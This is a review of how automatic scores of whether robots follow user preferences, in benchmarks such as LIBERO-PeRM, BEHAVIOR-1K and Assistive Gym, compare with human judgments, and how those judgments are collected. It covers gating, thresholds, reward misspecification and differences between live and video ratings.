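# Checking automatic measures of preference satisfaction in robots against human judgment

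## What is being checked, and against what

A robot benchmark is a fixed set of tasks for comparing policies, the programs that control robots. A policy turns what the robot senses into actions, and is usually a trained neural network. A rollout is one recorded attempt at a task, from start to finish. Comparing a handful of policies can take thousands of rollouts, more than anyone wants to watch, so most benchmarks use another program to score them. That program usually checks only whether the robot finished its task. Some newer benchmarks also score whether the robot did the task the way the user wanted, and it is much less obvious that a program can judge this. One way to find out is to have people judge the same rollouts and see whether the program's scores agree with their judgments.

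### A mug, a plate and a handle

In a simulated benchmark for personalized manipulation, *LIBERO-PeRM* (Li, Tang and colleagues, 2026) pairs the task of putting a white mug on a plate with a user's preference that the robot pick the mug up by its handle. The task and the preference need separate scores because the robot can do the task without satisfying the preference, or the reverse.

Task success means that the end state meets the task's goal, and the success rate is the share of rollouts that achieve it. LIBERO, the older benchmark on which Li and colleagues build, writes a goal as a set of predicates, which are statements about the scene that are true or false at any moment. *Structuring Robotic Harnesses Through Adversarial and Collaborative Play* (2026) gives the example On(bowl, plate), which is true when the bowl rests on the plate. The goal for the mug is On(mug, plate), which does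 not involve the handle. The simulator tests the goal after every control step and ends the episode as a success as soon as the goal holds, as *From Reasoning to Action* (2026) explains.

Preference satisfaction is the extent to which the robot did the task the way the user wanted, as distinct from whether it finished. Two yes-or-no questions, whether the mug is on the plate and whether the robot gripped it by the handle, give four possible outcomes. The table adds a fifth, which has the same answers to both questions as the best outcome.

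| What the robot does | Mug on the plate? | Picked up by the handle? | The user's view |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifts the mug by the handle and sets it down on the plate | yes | yes | content |
| Grips the mug around the body and sets it down on the plate | yes | no | the job is done, but not as asked |
| Lifts the mug by the handle and drops it short of the plate | no | yes | right grip, no mug on the plate |
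| Grips the mug around the body and drops it short of the plate | no | no | nothing went right |
| Lifts the mug by the handle and slams it down on the plate | yes | yes | unhappy |

A success rate scores the careful placement, the body grip and the slam the same. Adding a handle check separates out the body grip but still gives the slam a perfect score. *RoboGrade* (2026), a benchmark of execution quality, addresses this kind of problem by having annotators record harmful events and repeated attempts as well as completion. *RoboEval* (2025) points out that whole policies can also have the same success rate even when one is fluent and the other erratic.

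Most of the automatic scores being checked are scripted metrics, which hand-written rules compute from simulator states, trajectories or executed plans. Other benchmarks use a learned model to score the video. This model may be a vision-language judge, which is a general model that reads images and text and has been prompted to score robot videos. Or it may be an embodied reward model, which scores robot behavior from video and an instruction and is often used for training as well as evaluation.

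Human judgment commonly takes two forms. A human rating is one person's score for one rollout, on a scale or a slider. A pairwise preference is a person's choice of the better of two rollouts of the same task, or a tie. In *RoboArena*, Atreya, Pertsch and colleagues (2025) collect both from evaluators who run two policies back to back on a real robot without knowing which is which. The evaluator scores each rollout from 0 to 100 for progress on the task, picks a winner by whatever standard seems right, and writes down why. The scores and the preference can differ. For example, an evaluator could give 100 both to a rollout that sets the mug down carefully and to one that slams it down, and still prefer the careful one.

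### Three questions that people run together

A preference score can be wrong in three ways. The program may not detect what its rule describes, the rule may not capture the preference as the user stated it, or the stated preference may not capture what the user wanted. The same metric can pass one of these checks and fail another, and each check needs a different kind of human evidence.

The first thing to check is detection. For example, the rule might be that the robot's fingers touch only the handle when the mug leaves the table. A simulator's state includes which surfaces are in contact, but programmers often read a more convenient quantity instead. Song, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Phantom Success, Silent Failure*, describe a check for whether the robot has put an object down on a stand. The check uses the command sent to the gripper, not the state of the fingers, to decide whether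 the robot has let go, so it accepts a computer mouse still hanging in the gripper above the stand if the "open" command has been sent. Detection is harder on physical robots because no simulator state is available. For this reason, *How Visible Are Silent Manipulation Failures?* (2026) uses separate labels for the true outcome and for the success flag that a robot could compute from its own joint and gripper readings. Gripper readings alone might show that the fingers closed on something about as thick as a handle, but the rim of a mug can be about that thick too.

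To test detection, researchers can give people the rule and a good camera angle, and ask them to apply the rule whether or not they like it. *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks* (2021), a paper about labeling text, calls this the prescriptive approach, in which annotators encode the one belief set out in the guidelines. In simulation, an exact contact log may be more accurate than any annotator, so people are most useful for this test when the program works from images.

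A program can apply its rule flawlessly even if the rule is a poor version of "pick it up by the handle". Somebody has to decide whether the robot may steady the object's body with a knuckle while gripping the handle, or lift by the handle and then shift its grip to the body in mid-air. *When the World Is the Test Suite* (2026), a survey of coding agents that control robots, treats this as a general difference between physical tasks and software. Software projects often have tests that encode the expected behavior, whereas a physical instruction usually leaves unstated how far a drawer must open or where an object must end up. A rule that requires less than the instruction passes bad rollouts, which Song and colleagues call phantom success, and one that requires more fails good rollouts, which they call silent failure. They use the same names when the fault lies in detection.

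Song and colleagues judge whether a check has erred by comparing it with the judgment of a person who reads the instruction and looks at the scene. This is the right kind of evidence for whether a rule fits the stated preference, provided the person does not know the rule. In the automated part of their audit, they hide the check's code from the model that reviews the images, so that its reading of the task cannot follow the check's logic. Human annotators should likewise not see the rule. If they are shown a definition of a handle grasp, they will apply it, and their labels will again test whether the check detects what the definition describes, rather than whether the definition fits the preference.

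The remaining gap is between what users say and what they want. Xu, Yang and colleagues (2025) argue in *Inferring the Unspoken* that instructions are never complete, because speakers leave out what they expect a listener to supply. A robot told to "prepare an apple" has to decide whether to wash it or cut it, and people have different preferences that they don't often mention. Users who ask for a mug also don't tell the robot not to slam it down. The reason for a request matters too. If the user asked the robot to hold the mug by its handle to keep greasy fingers off the rim, gripping the handle with one finger on the rim follows the instruction but defeats its purpose.

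People also may not know what they want until they see it. *Who Validates the Validators?* (2024), a study of people grading the output of language models, describes "criteria drift", in which grading led participants to change or refine their criteria. The same could easily happen to someone watching a robot handle their dishes for the first time.

Only users can supply evidence here, and they have to report their own satisfaction rather than apply a criterion. The text-labeling paper calls this descriptive annotation, which invites subjectivity. Users can give an overall rating or a pairwise preference, preferably with a written reason, because researchers cannot tell from a low rating alone whether the user minded the grip or the slam. Strangers can only guess at a user's reaction, though perhaps rather well. If a benchmark's designers wrote the list of preferences themselves, there is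 no user to ask, so researchers would have to recruit people who do want their mugs lifted by the handle, or who can convincingly imagine wanting it.

Wallach, Desai and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, use ideas from social-science measurement to explain why these questions are so often confused. They distinguish a background concept, with all its loose meanings, from a systematized concept, which is an explicit definition, and both from the instrument that produces the measurements. Debates about the definition are conceptual, and debates about the instrument are operational. They argue that machine-learning researchers tend to go directly from the background concept to the instrument, so nobody can tell exactly what it measures. In the mug case, the background concept is what the user wants, the systematized concept is the rule, and the instrument is the program. The user's sentence is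 an extra step between the want and the rule, and meaning can be lost there too.

A single agreement figure can hide the reasons a measure agrees or disagrees with human judgment. Suppose a handle score matches users' overall ratings poorly. The program may be missing handle grips, the rule may be too strict, or users may care more about slamming, and the figure alone can't distinguish these explanations. Similarly, near-perfect agreement with annotators who were given the rule is good evidence that the program detects what the rule describes, but almost no evidence about whether anyone would want the robot in their kitchen.

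### How an error in the score reaches the robot

*No Free Checker* (Wan, Yue and colleagues, 2026), a survey of roughly 150 scoring methods, lists uses for scores at several stages of a robot's development, including filtering demonstrations, supplying rewards in training and evaluating the finished policy. A flawed score can therefore do more harm than it would if scores were only reported in papers.

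When a metric is used to rank policies, the effect of its errors depends on whether they affect all policies equally. If a handle check misses one grip in ten regardless of policy, the gaps between policies shrink, but their order stays the same given enough rollouts. If it mostly misses grips from the left, it penalizes policies that approach from the left. It therefore helps to distinguish policy-level agreement, where the metric and people agree on which policies are better on average, from rollout-level agreement, where they agree on individual attempts. A metric can have decent policy-level agreement even when its rollout-level agreement is poor.

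Data selection requires the individual verdicts to be right. *SITCOM* (2025) built a training set by running an existing model, selecting successful attempts with heuristic rules, and then having people filter the results. Without the human filtering, every rollout that the rules wrongly accepted would become an example for the next policy to imitate. For instance, a success rule that ignores the grip would accept rollouts in which the robot held a mug by its body.

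The most direct route is the training reward. Reinforcement learning searches for the policy with the highest expected reward, so the designer has to specify a reward for which that policy achieves the real objective (Lee, Wagenmaker and colleagues, 2026, *RoboReward*). *π∗0.6* (2025) derives its reward from a success label with a simple rule. Each step of an episode subtracts one point, except the last, which subtracts nothing if the label is "success" and a large constant if it is "failure". If the label in the mug example covers only the plate, using the handle earns nothing. Since each extra step loses a point, gripping the body earns a higher reward if it is quicker.

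Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *CriticHack*, work out what such a reward does to a policy that training keeps close to its starting point. In the ideal case, training reweights the rollouts the policy already produces:

$$p_{\text{new}}(\tau) \propto p_{\text{old}}(\tau)\, e^{R(\tau)/\beta}$$

Here $\tau$ is a rollout, $R(\tau)$ is its score, and $\beta$ sets how strongly training holds the policy to its old behavior. In an invented example, 10% of rollouts before training place the mug while gripping it by the handle, 20% place it while gripping it by the body, and 70% fail. Both kinds of placement get the same score, which is high enough to quadruple their weight relative to failures. After rescaling, the shares are about 21%, 42% and 37%. Task success has risen from 30% to 63%, but the behavior the user asked the robot to avoid has also roughly doubled.

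Luo and colleagues study a real case with the same structure. They told a robot to open the middle drawer and trained it against an embodied reward model that also gave high scores to opening the upper one. Correct openings and wrong-drawer openings rose together, so the success rate alone would not have revealed the problem. An error can matter even without training. Tian, Wu and Bajcsy (2026), in *Position*, describe robots that use a fixed policy to propose several candidate actions and then execute the one with the best score.

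### The logic of the check

Validating a score means having a program and people independently judge the same rollouts, then measuring how far their judgments agree beyond chance. If the rollouts differed, a difference in judgment could just reflect a difference in what the robot did. Independence means that the people do not see the program's scores and that nobody tuned the program on the ratings used to test it. *Measurement Without Validity* (2026) calls this kind of evidence criterion validity, the correlation of a score with an external criterion. It is one part of construct validity, which *Measuring what Matters* (2025) defines as whether a test measures the phenomenon it is intended to measure. The human judgments serve as the reference, as they do for Tian and colleagues, but they are imperfect. If two people watch the robot put down the same mug and one calls it a slam while the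 other calls it brisk, no single verdict can match both. Inter-rater reliability, which is how consistently different people judge the same rollouts, therefore limits how much agreement a metric can show, and a figure that looks mediocre may be close to the best available. Even highly reliable judgments can miss what the user wanted, because a panel of strangers can agree unanimously that the robot used the handle without learning that the user wanted the rim kept clean.

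## How benchmarks turn a preference into a score

Li and colleagues compared LIBERO-PeRM with 16 other manipulation benchmarks and found that only theirs scored preferences. It covers 37 single preferences and 18 pairs. To turn a request like "pick it up by the handle" into a percentage, they had to choose what to measure, divide the measurements into levels, and decide how to treat rollouts that failed the task. A user could reasonably disagree with any of these choices.

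### What the program looks at

Li and colleagues sort preferences by the part of the robot's behavior that they constrain, and each type has its own kind of check.

| Type | Number | Examples | What the program checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Motion | 8 | speed up; move higher; keep away from the stove | quantities computed from the trajectory, such as the number of steps or the distance to the stove |
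| Skill | 14 | pick by handle; push instead of picking up; lay the object down when placing | the robot's position at key waypoints, plus a vision-language model's reading of images |
| User profile | 15 | prefer red objects; prefer dairy products; upper drawer for food and drink | which steps the robot carried out, and on which objects |

Motion checks still require someone to choose what to measure, although they seem the safest of these because a simulator records the whole trajectory. *Self-Labeled Preference Transfer for Steerable Robot Manipulation* (Hong, Peng and colleagues, 2026) scores whether a robot keeps well away from an obstacle. It takes the stretch of the path between 25% and 85% of the rollout, draws a straight line between its ends, and measures how far the path bulges away from that line. A bulge of more than 15.01 cm counts as a wide detour. The formula does not include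 the obstacle's position, so a robot that swung out early and then cut back close to a vase would pass. This hardly matters for the paper's scripted demonstrations, which either go straight or detour by 20 to 25 cm, but a trained policy may move in ways that the scripts do not.

For skill preferences, Li and colleagues combine waypoints with images. They ask the vision-language model only about what a still frame can show, such as where the gripper touches the object and from which direction it approaches, and tell it to answer "unverifiable" if the frames are inconclusive. If independent judgments of the same rollout conflict, they re-evaluate it. The prompt includes the planned steps and a description of how the preferred version of the skill should look, so the model applies a given definition instead of inferring what the user meant. Li and colleagues report failure rates below 23% for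 each of the tasks they give such models, which are editing layouts, planning and inspecting images. They don't define a failure, so these figures are only a rough guide to how often the image check misjudges a handle grip.

A user profile becomes a list of required, prohibited and ordered steps, each pairing a skill with an object. If the user prefers red objects, the list might require the robot to pick up the red mug. The program then compares the list with what the robot did. This check is very precise, but it doesn't always measure preference satisfaction separately from task success. The strongest of the six policies that Li and colleagues tested, π0.5, completed 97.6% of tasks when they stated no preference and 19.1% when they gave it a user profile. Its preference satisfaction on the profile tasks was also 19.1%, and the two rates matched for each of the other five policies too. It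 seems that a robot that takes the wrong object usually fails the task as well, in which case the preference score adds no information. The two rates differed after fine-tuning, especially on unfamiliar layouts, where the success rate was 34.0% and satisfaction 20.6%.

### From a measurement to four levels

Whether the robot chose the red mug is a yes-or-no question, but speed and clearance are continuous. To put them on a common scale, Li and colleagues give every rollout a label *d* of 0, 1/4, 3/4 or 1. They set the boundaries for continuous quantities using trajectory statistics and human inspection, but the paper doesn't list them.

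Suppose, using invented numbers, that for "speed up" a rollout of up to 120 steps earns 1, up to 160 earns 3/4, up to 200 earns 1/4, and anything longer earns 0. A robot that takes 160 steps then scores three times as much as one that takes 161, although nobody watching could tell them apart. Robots that take 121 and 160 steps get the same score, although people might well notice the difference. The levels are also unevenly spaced, so moving from 1/4 to 3/4 adds twice as much to an average as moving from 3/4 to 1. No ratings in the paper show that users consider the first improvement twice as large.

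Hong and colleagues use a single threshold for each preference and publish all of them. They derive the thresholds from demonstrations and fix them before testing a policy on a new task, so they can't adjust them afterwards to make a result look better. In their demonstrations of high and low grasps, a script grips the object either at 20 to 30% of its height or at 70 to 80%. The threshold, a gripper position 6.83 cm above the object's reference point, separates these two scripted styles. Hong and colleagues report no human ratings that could show whether a person would call a grasp at 7 cm "high".

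### Multiplying by task success

Li and colleagues then combine the labels with task success. Their preference satisfaction score, SA, is

$$SA = \frac{s_1 d_1 + s_2 d_2 + \dots + s_N d_N}{N}$$

where $N$ is the number of rollouts, $d_n$ is the label of the $n$-th rollout, and $s_n$ is 1 if that rollout meets the task's goal and 0 if it doesn't. A failed rollout therefore adds nothing, however well the robot followed the preference. Gating is the usual name for this.

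An invented policy, A, has four rollouts with labels 1, 3/4, 1/4 and 1, and the last rollout fails its task. Its success rate is 3/4, or 0.75. Counting the failed rollout as 0, its SA is (1 + 3/4 + 1/4 + 0)/4, or 0.5. The table compares A with three other invented policies that have the same SA. Parentheses mark failed rollouts.

| Policy | Labels | Success rate | SA | Average label without gating |
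|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1, 3/4, 1/4, (1) | 0.75 | 0.5 | 0.75 |
| B | 3/4, 3/4, 1/4, 1/4 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| C | 1, 1, (1), (1) | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
| D | 1, 1, (0), (0) | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Policies B and C have the same SA, although they need quite different fixes. B always finishes the job but often disregards the user, while C does exactly as the user asked but drops things half the time. Dividing SA by the success rate distinguishes them, because it gives the average label among successful rollouts, which is 0.5 for B and 1 for C. It doesn't distinguish C from D, which have the same success rate and SA. Only the labels of the failed rollouts, which gating discards, show that D ignored the preference whenever it failed.

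SA is easy to misread on its own because it also falls when the robot fails more tasks. In the published results, π0.5 fine-tuned on preference demonstrations had an SA of 82.5% on familiar layouts and 28.4% on unfamiliar ones. Its success rate fell from 85.0% to 37.5%, and the average label among successful rollouts fell from about 0.97 to 0.76. If that average had stayed at 0.97, SA would still have dropped to about 36%, so failed tasks, rather than forgotten preferences, account for roughly 46 of the 54 percentage points lost.

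Before fine-tuning, the same policy had the opposite problem. On skill preferences, it completed every task but had an SA of 25%, so it was plainly ignoring the user's preferences. That average could mean that every rollout earned 1/4, or that one in four earned 1 and the rest earned 0. The paper also gives π0.5 an overall SA of 37.9% before fine-tuning, which can't be an average of its SAs on the three preference types because it is higher than all of them. The figures for each type are safer to use than the combined ones.

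Hong and colleagues avoid the ambiguity by separately reporting how often the robot followed the preference, how often it finished the task, and how often it did both. In one experiment, each command specified how high to release an object and where to place it. A policy trained only on other tasks followed both preferences in 62.5% of rollouts, finished the task in 33.8%, and did both in 29.4%. Ordinary fine-tuning on the new task raised task completion to 90.6% but cut preference following to 42.5%. The joint rate rose to 40.0%, so someone who saw only this gated score would conclude that fine-tuning had made the robot better at following preferences.

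Gating on task success is still useful because, without it, a robot that never moves would get full marks for keeping clear of the stove. Placement has a similar problem. Hong and colleagues distinguish the center of a receptacle from its corner by a distance of 5.36 cm, and if that is the only rule, an object dropped on the far side of the table counts as "corner". Labels from failed rollouts are therefore worth reporting separately, but they aren't always reliable.

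LIBERO-PeRM also has rules for scoring conflicting instructions. If two preferences are incompatible, Li and colleagues count whichever one the robot satisfied better. If a preference is incompatible with the task, completing the task takes priority, although someone who told a robot to stay away from a hot stove might prefer that it leave the job unfinished. Li and colleagues describe these rules as conventions and note that the rules don't test whether the robot should have asked the user.

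### What people checked

In LIBERO-PeRM, contributors inspected a sample of the generated demonstrations along with their satisfaction labels and metrics, and a second group then reviewed the same material. The reviewers initially disagreed on 11.8% of cases, which they re-examined together before including them. In a separate survey, 15 people rated the preferences and demonstrations on 10-point scales. The preferences averaged 8.35 for plausibility in a real household, and the demonstrations averaged 9.11 for resembling how a person would do the task while satisfying the preference.

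The reviewers checked demonstrations that the pipeline generates specifically to satisfy the preference, which is close to checking the score but leaves out the awkward cases that policies produce, such as a grip half on the handle or a detour that starts too late. A score has to get those cases right to be useful for evaluation. The reviewers could also see the label while judging, which makes it easier to agree with it. The disagreement rate is hard to interpret without knowing how many items the reviewers rejected. If two reviewers each rejected 6.3% of items completely at random, they would disagree on 11.8% of all items. The reported rate could therefore come from careful reviewers or from reviewers who had no shared idea of which items were faulty.

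The survey didn't involve the score. A participant can find it plausible that someone wants a robot to speed up, and think the fast demonstration looks natural, without having a view on whether a 150-step rollout deserves 3/4 or 1/4. The survey's two scales also have little to do with each other. Participants rated the user-profile demonstrations almost perfectly human, at 9.93, but rated the profile preferences the least plausible of the three types, at 7.73. Li and colleagues call the survey initial validation and say it doesn't replace larger studies or studies with real robots. To find out whether users agree with SA, researchers would have to show people rollouts from policies like π0.5, including the bad ones, ask how well each satisfied the preference, and compare the answers with *d*.

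Anyone who adds a preference to the benchmark runs a small test of its metric. They supply one demonstration and a description of what should count as satisfying the preference, then run three to five trials on each task to see whether the metric correctly detects when the preference is satisfied. For a preference that applies to about five tasks, this means 15 to 25 trials and takes about 20 minutes. The test is coarse, because even if 20 trials show no errors, the true error rate could be as high as 14% at the 95% confidence level. The trials also use trajectories that the pipeline generated to follow the preference, so they are better at exposing a metric that rejects good grips than one that accepts bad ones.

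### Preferences that no program could check

Li and colleagues included a preference only if it was expressible in language, possible in the existing scenes, compatible with the task's goal, reusable across tasks or layouts, and measurable by an automatic metric. They explicitly left out subjective judgments that they couldn't map to something observable.

Including only preferences that a program can check is sensible for a benchmark that has to run unattended, but it skews the coverage. "Rotate when moving" and "throw instead of placing" meet this condition. "Arrange the table so that it looks inviting" could never qualify, and "be careful with that, it was my grandmother's" could qualify only if somebody first reduced it to a speed limit. If a future study found that users agree closely with SA, the result would apply to preferences selected for being easy to measure. It would be weak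 evidence about other preferences, where programs and people are more likely to disagree.

One part of LIBERO-PeRM rewrites the prompts so that the robot must infer the preference from context. The request to use the handle becomes a remark that the mug has just come out of the microwave and is too hot to touch. The check is still whether the robot grips the handle, so Li and colleagues have decided in advance what the remark means. A user who made it might have cared more about where the handle would point afterwards, so that somebody could pick the mug up.

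### Scoring the end state

Other household benchmarks express what people want as a condition on the final state. *BEHAVIOR-1K* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) defines 1,000 everyday activities with goal predicates like LIBERO's, in a language introduced in *BEHAVIOR* (2021). These predicates can capture a preference that affects the final state, such as having the mug on a coaster, but not a preference that the robot hold the mug by its handle, because the mug looks the same afterwards.

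*BEHAVIOR-1K* involved people much more than LIBERO-PeRM did, but at an earlier stage. The team asked 1,461 people how much they wanted a robot to do various activities, collected 50 ratings for each of 2,090 activities, and drew most of the benchmark from the top of the list. Lay annotators then wrote the goal definitions, and five experienced annotators rated them from 1 to 5. The average rating for "Is this definition reasonable?" was 4.975. This is evidence that the rules make sense to readers, but it doesn't show that people who watched a robot would agree with the verdicts. The team also collected only one definition per activity, so the benchmark can't capture two people meaning different things by a clean kitchen. Its filter resembles the one in LIBERO-PeRM, since it removed activities that need arrangements too fine for the language to describe, such as setting up a nativity scene.

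The team found one place where the previous version's rules departed from ordinary judgment. Opening a window by a crack switched it from "not open" to "open" and could complete the activity, although few people would call such a window open. In the new version, if an annotator writes that something is not open, it must be decisively closed, and positions in between count as neither open nor closed. The team acknowledges that this relies on an assumption about what annotators meant.

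The BEHAVIOR Challenge, an annual competition, uses the same predicates to give partial credit. According to its *Evaluation and Rules* for 2026, the score for a task is the share of its goal predicates that hold at the end, so a robot that satisfies three out of four gets 0.75. If a goal has alternative versions, the program uses the one that the result matches best, as the competition's *Challenge Leaderboard* explains. Every predicate counts equally, whether it concerns the roast in the oven or a napkin. The organizers also compare the robot's time and distance moved with averages from 200 human demonstrations per task, but they use these measures only to break ties, so how the robot does the task has almost no effect on its rank.

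*Housekeep* (2022) bases its score directly on human opinion. Its designers collected data on where people think objects belong in tidy and untidy houses, then used the data both to create the tidying problems and to score the robots, so nobody had to guess a threshold. However, people judged where objects belong, not anything a robot did, and the benchmark was meant to test common sense rather than knowledge of one person's habits. *PersONAL* (2025) deals with particular people, in requests such as "find Lily's backpack". The scene description states who owns what, so there is a correct answer, and the benchmark is concerned with which object the robot finds, not how it behaves on the way.

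### Adding up costs

When a robot washes or feeds someone, the manner of doing it matters at every moment, and an end state isn't enough. Erickson, Gangaram and colleagues (2019), in *Assistive Gym*, a simulator for robots that assist people with disabilities, therefore compute a preference reward at every time step:

$$r_H(s) = -\sum_{i=1}^{7} \alpha_i\, \omega_i\, C_i(s)$$

Each $C_i(s)$ is a penalty for something a person might dislike in state $s$, $\omega_i$ is its weight, and $\alpha_i$ is 1 if the penalty applies to the task and 0 otherwise. The seven penalties cover fast arm movements, force applied away from the target, force above 10 newtons near the target, spilled food or water, food or water entering the mouth too fast, clothing that presses on the body, and high pressure from large tools. Spilling has a weight of 1, fast movement 0.25, and force away from the target 0.01.

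Under these weights, one unit of spilling lowers the score as much as four units of speed or a hundred units of misplaced force. The weights are the same for every simulated person, though someone with fragile skin would presumably set them differently. When Erickson and colleagues introduce the formula, they describe it as a baseline set of preferences and cite earlier research on why such preferences matter, but they give no ratings to support the weights.

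*Assistax* (Hinckeldey, Fosong and colleagues, 2025), a newer simulator inspired by this one, gives each simulated person their own preferred ranges of force and speed, a dislike of repeated poking, and weights for how much they care about each. The researchers sample 610 combinations at random from a constrained set of possibilities, not from patient data. They scale the preference part to between 40% and 50% of the maximum reward per step and add it to the task reward. Adding has a different weakness from gating. A robot that touches the arm gently and steadily, but away from the itch, can earn preference reward without relieving the itch, and the total doesn't show which part the reward came from.

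### Human ratings inside the score

*In-situ Value-aligned Human-Robot Interactions with Physical Constraints* (Li, Jiao and colleagues, 2025) combines human ratings with a computed score. Its benchmark takes 15 activities from BEHAVIOR-1K, such as tidying a table and unloading a car, and attaches a preference to each type of task. For tidying tables, the user wants everything laid flat and not stacked. Participants rate an image of the final scene from 0 to 10 against the preference. A program separately computes an objective score from weighted features chosen to suit that preference, and the overall score is the average of the two.

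Because people and a program scored the same results, the researchers could have tested the program against human judgment. But they report neither the number of raters nor how closely the two scores agreed, and averaging the scores hides any disagreement. A scene that people rate 9 and the program rates 3 gets a 6, the same as a scene that both rate 6. The researchers also rescale the program's score so that the worst result gets 0 and the best gets 10. Adding one terrible result to the comparison can therefore raise the program's scores for the others, while people's ratings don't shift in this way. Raters also see only the final image, so their ratings can't reflect objections to anything that happened before it.

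*AdaptArena* (2026), a benchmark for agents that browse the web, uses a program to test whether the agent completed its task. Separately, a language model reads the full record of the agent's actions and judges whether they followed the user's preference. The researchers then compare the model's judgments with independent human annotations using Cohen's kappa, a statistic that corrects for chance agreement.

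## How human judgments of robot behavior are collected

Human judgments can come from the person the robot served, an evaluator standing next to the robot, or a stranger watching a video. These people can rate rollouts, choose between them, or sort possible actions into acceptable and unacceptable ones. An automatic measure that matches one kind of judgment may not match another, so its agreement with human judgment is hard to interpret without knowing who the judges were, what they saw and how they answered.

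### Users, strangers and evaluators

The user seems the obvious person to ask about preference satisfaction. In an early study, Foster, Giuliani and Knoll (2009), in *Comparing Objective and Subjective Measures of Usability in a Human-Robot Dialogue System*, tested whether logged measures could predict how satisfied users were. A robot with two arms and a talking head taught each participant to build three wooden toys, handing over some of the pieces. Afterwards, the participants filled in a 47-item questionnaire. Foster and colleagues then looked for the combination of measures, such as session length and failed hand-overs, that best predicted the answers of the 40 people they analyzed. For overall satisfaction on a five-point scale, they arrived at

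$$\text{satisfaction} = 3.73 - 0.36\,N(\text{repetitions}) + 0.31\,N(\text{turns})$$

Here "repetitions" is how often the participant asked the robot to repeat an instruction, "turns" is how often the robot took a turn in the dialogue, and $N$ converts each count into standard deviations above or below the average. The formula explains only 6% of the variation in satisfaction, and formulas for the other subjective measures explain between 4% and 20%. The positive weight on turns contradicts earlier work on a system for looking up information, whose users were less satisfied after longer dialogues. Foster and colleagues suggest that people may have enjoyed the novelty of talking to a robot. The weight is hard to interpret, though, because each repetition presumably added a turn.

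The low figures result partly from the study's design. Each participant rated a single session, so a generous rater and a harsh one would give different ratings to identical sessions, and the difference could not be predicted from the logs. If each person had rated several sessions, the researchers could have checked whether the measures predicted which ones that person preferred.

Success at the task did not predict satisfaction either. Only 55% of participants built the first toy, a windmill, correctly, and on average they got 72% of the three toys right. Yet they rated their own task success at 4.1 out of 5, and the share of toys they had built correctly made no significant contribution to any of the formulas. A user's rating can therefore be poor evidence of whether the task was done correctly, even though it may be good evidence of whether the user was content.

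Guy Hoffman's 2019 work on fluency, or how smoothly partners coordinate their actions, also compared timing measures with human judgments, but the judges were not the robot's partners. Weiss, Jacotin and colleagues (2023) write in *Analyzing the Fluency of Human-Robot Interactions* that Hoffman's judges watched online videos of a simulated person and robot taking turns at a task. Two of his four measures, the human's idle time and functional delay (the wait between one partner finishing and the other starting), correlated with how fluent the viewers found the teamwork. The robot's idle time and the share of time that both partners were active did not.

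Oddly, the viewers found the teamwork more fluent when the human was idle for longer. Hoffman speculated that they saw idle time as a chance to rest. Someone who had to wait for the robot, rather than watch, might have judged the idle time differently.

Weiss and colleagues repeated the test with videos of a real person and a real robot arm. About 50 viewers per measure watched three versions of the task and rated eight statements after each. The human was idle for 86% of the task in one version and 73% in another, but the evidence was against any effect on seven of the eight ratings. Weiss and colleagues describe this as consistent with Hoffman's finding, although they also report that he found an effect. Their clearest result, which also differs from his, was that viewers rated the team as more fluent when the partners spent more time working simultaneously and less time both idle. Some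 of the timing differences were small enough that viewers may have missed them. Even so, Hoffman's correlations only weakly support using these measures to score new robots, and they are not evidence of how satisfied people are when they work with one.

Strangers are especially poorly suited to judging personalized robots because they don't have the preferences in question, but some recent studies still use them. *M2HRI* (2026), which presents a system that gives robots personalities and memories, showed recorded interactions to 105 online participants. Such viewers can judge whether a robot seems to remember someone, but not whether that person is pleased about it. *A Causal Approach to Predicting and Improving Human Perceptions* (2026) reports a survey in which viewers watched top-down videos of a person following a robot and rated how competent they thought that person had found the robot.

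Such guesses aren't necessarily bad. In *More than Chit-Chat* (2024), online participants watched recordings of five people making small talk with a robot and raised some of the same concerns as the in-person participants. Recordings capture most of what matters in a conversation, but they don't show why a user asked a robot to grip a mug by the handle.

In tests of robot arms, the judge is often a researcher standing beside the robot. In *Robot Learning as an Empirical Science*, Kress-Gazit, Hashimoto and colleagues (2024) describe how three of them watched a robot pour ice from a cup into a sink, hesitate, put the cup down on the table and tip it over. Two called this a failure and the third a success. They recommend that the behavior's designer write detailed criteria in advance and that someone else apply them. They also advise against using an evaluator who recorded the demonstrations,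 since that person knows how to arrange a scene to help the robot succeed. These precautions should make the judgments more consistent, but they don't show whether a user would mind the tipped cup.

### In the room or on a screen

Video makes it easier to recruit many judges. *Animation Techniques in Human-Robot Interaction User Studies* (2018), a literature review, counted 402 participants in six video studies and 778 in 22 live studies. However, most of the 402 came from one large online study, and the typical video study was only slightly larger than the typical live one. Video also shows every participant exactly the same behavior, which *M2HRI* gives as its reason for using recordings.

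Early evidence suggested that people judge live and recorded robots similarly. In a 2006 pilot, Woods, Walters and colleagues had people judge the direction from which a robot approached them to deliver an object, both live and on video. They found moderate to high agreement between the live and video judgments, but warned against treating video as a replacement for live trials.

Newer results support the warning. Schreiter, Rüppel and colleagues (2026), in *Legible and Intuitive Multi-modal Robot State and Intent Communication*, tested how well people understood signals from a mobile robot, such as a warning that it was about to turn. The robot used either colored lights or a small humanoid, mounted on top, that spoke and gestured. On average, 97 people who watched videos online interpreted 65% of the signals correctly, compared with 35% for 139 others who watched the robot in a museum.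 Understanding dropped more for the lights than for speech and gesture, so the setting affected the comparison between the two designs as well as the overall level. Besides the robot's physical presence, the settings differed in that museum visitors watched in groups of up to 30 and online viewers could replay the videos. The study measured understanding, not preference, though people who misread a robot's signals will probably judge its behavior differently too.

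Tashiro, Yonezawa and Yamazoe (2025), in *Unconscious and Intentional Human Motion Cues for Expressive Robot-Arm Motion Design*, had the same ten people judge a robot arm live and then on video. The arm moved a game piece, and each version changed its speed or the length of a pause in one phase of the movement. Some of these changes significantly affected how lifelike or intelligent the arm seemed live, but none did on video. In both settings, people tended to find a faster placement rushed, though neither result was statistically significant. Video may therefore be better for collecting specific complaints, such as that the robot slammed the mug down, than overall impressions. The evidence for this is weak because the study had only ten participants, who all saw the live robot first.

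If video weakened every impression by the same amount, ratings based on video would still rank policies correctly. *Impact of Different Failures on a Robot's Perceived Reliability* (2026) cites some experiments in which online and in-person effects differed only in size, and others that suggest differences in kind. Either kind of difference could make thresholds wrong. *Examining the Difference in Human Behavior Between Virtual and Real-World Human-Robot Teaming* (2026) describes one study in which participants let a real robot come closer than a virtual one, and another in which differences in distance shrank over time. A benchmark that defined "too close" from the responses of people in virtual reality might penalize distances that nobody minds in a real kitchen.

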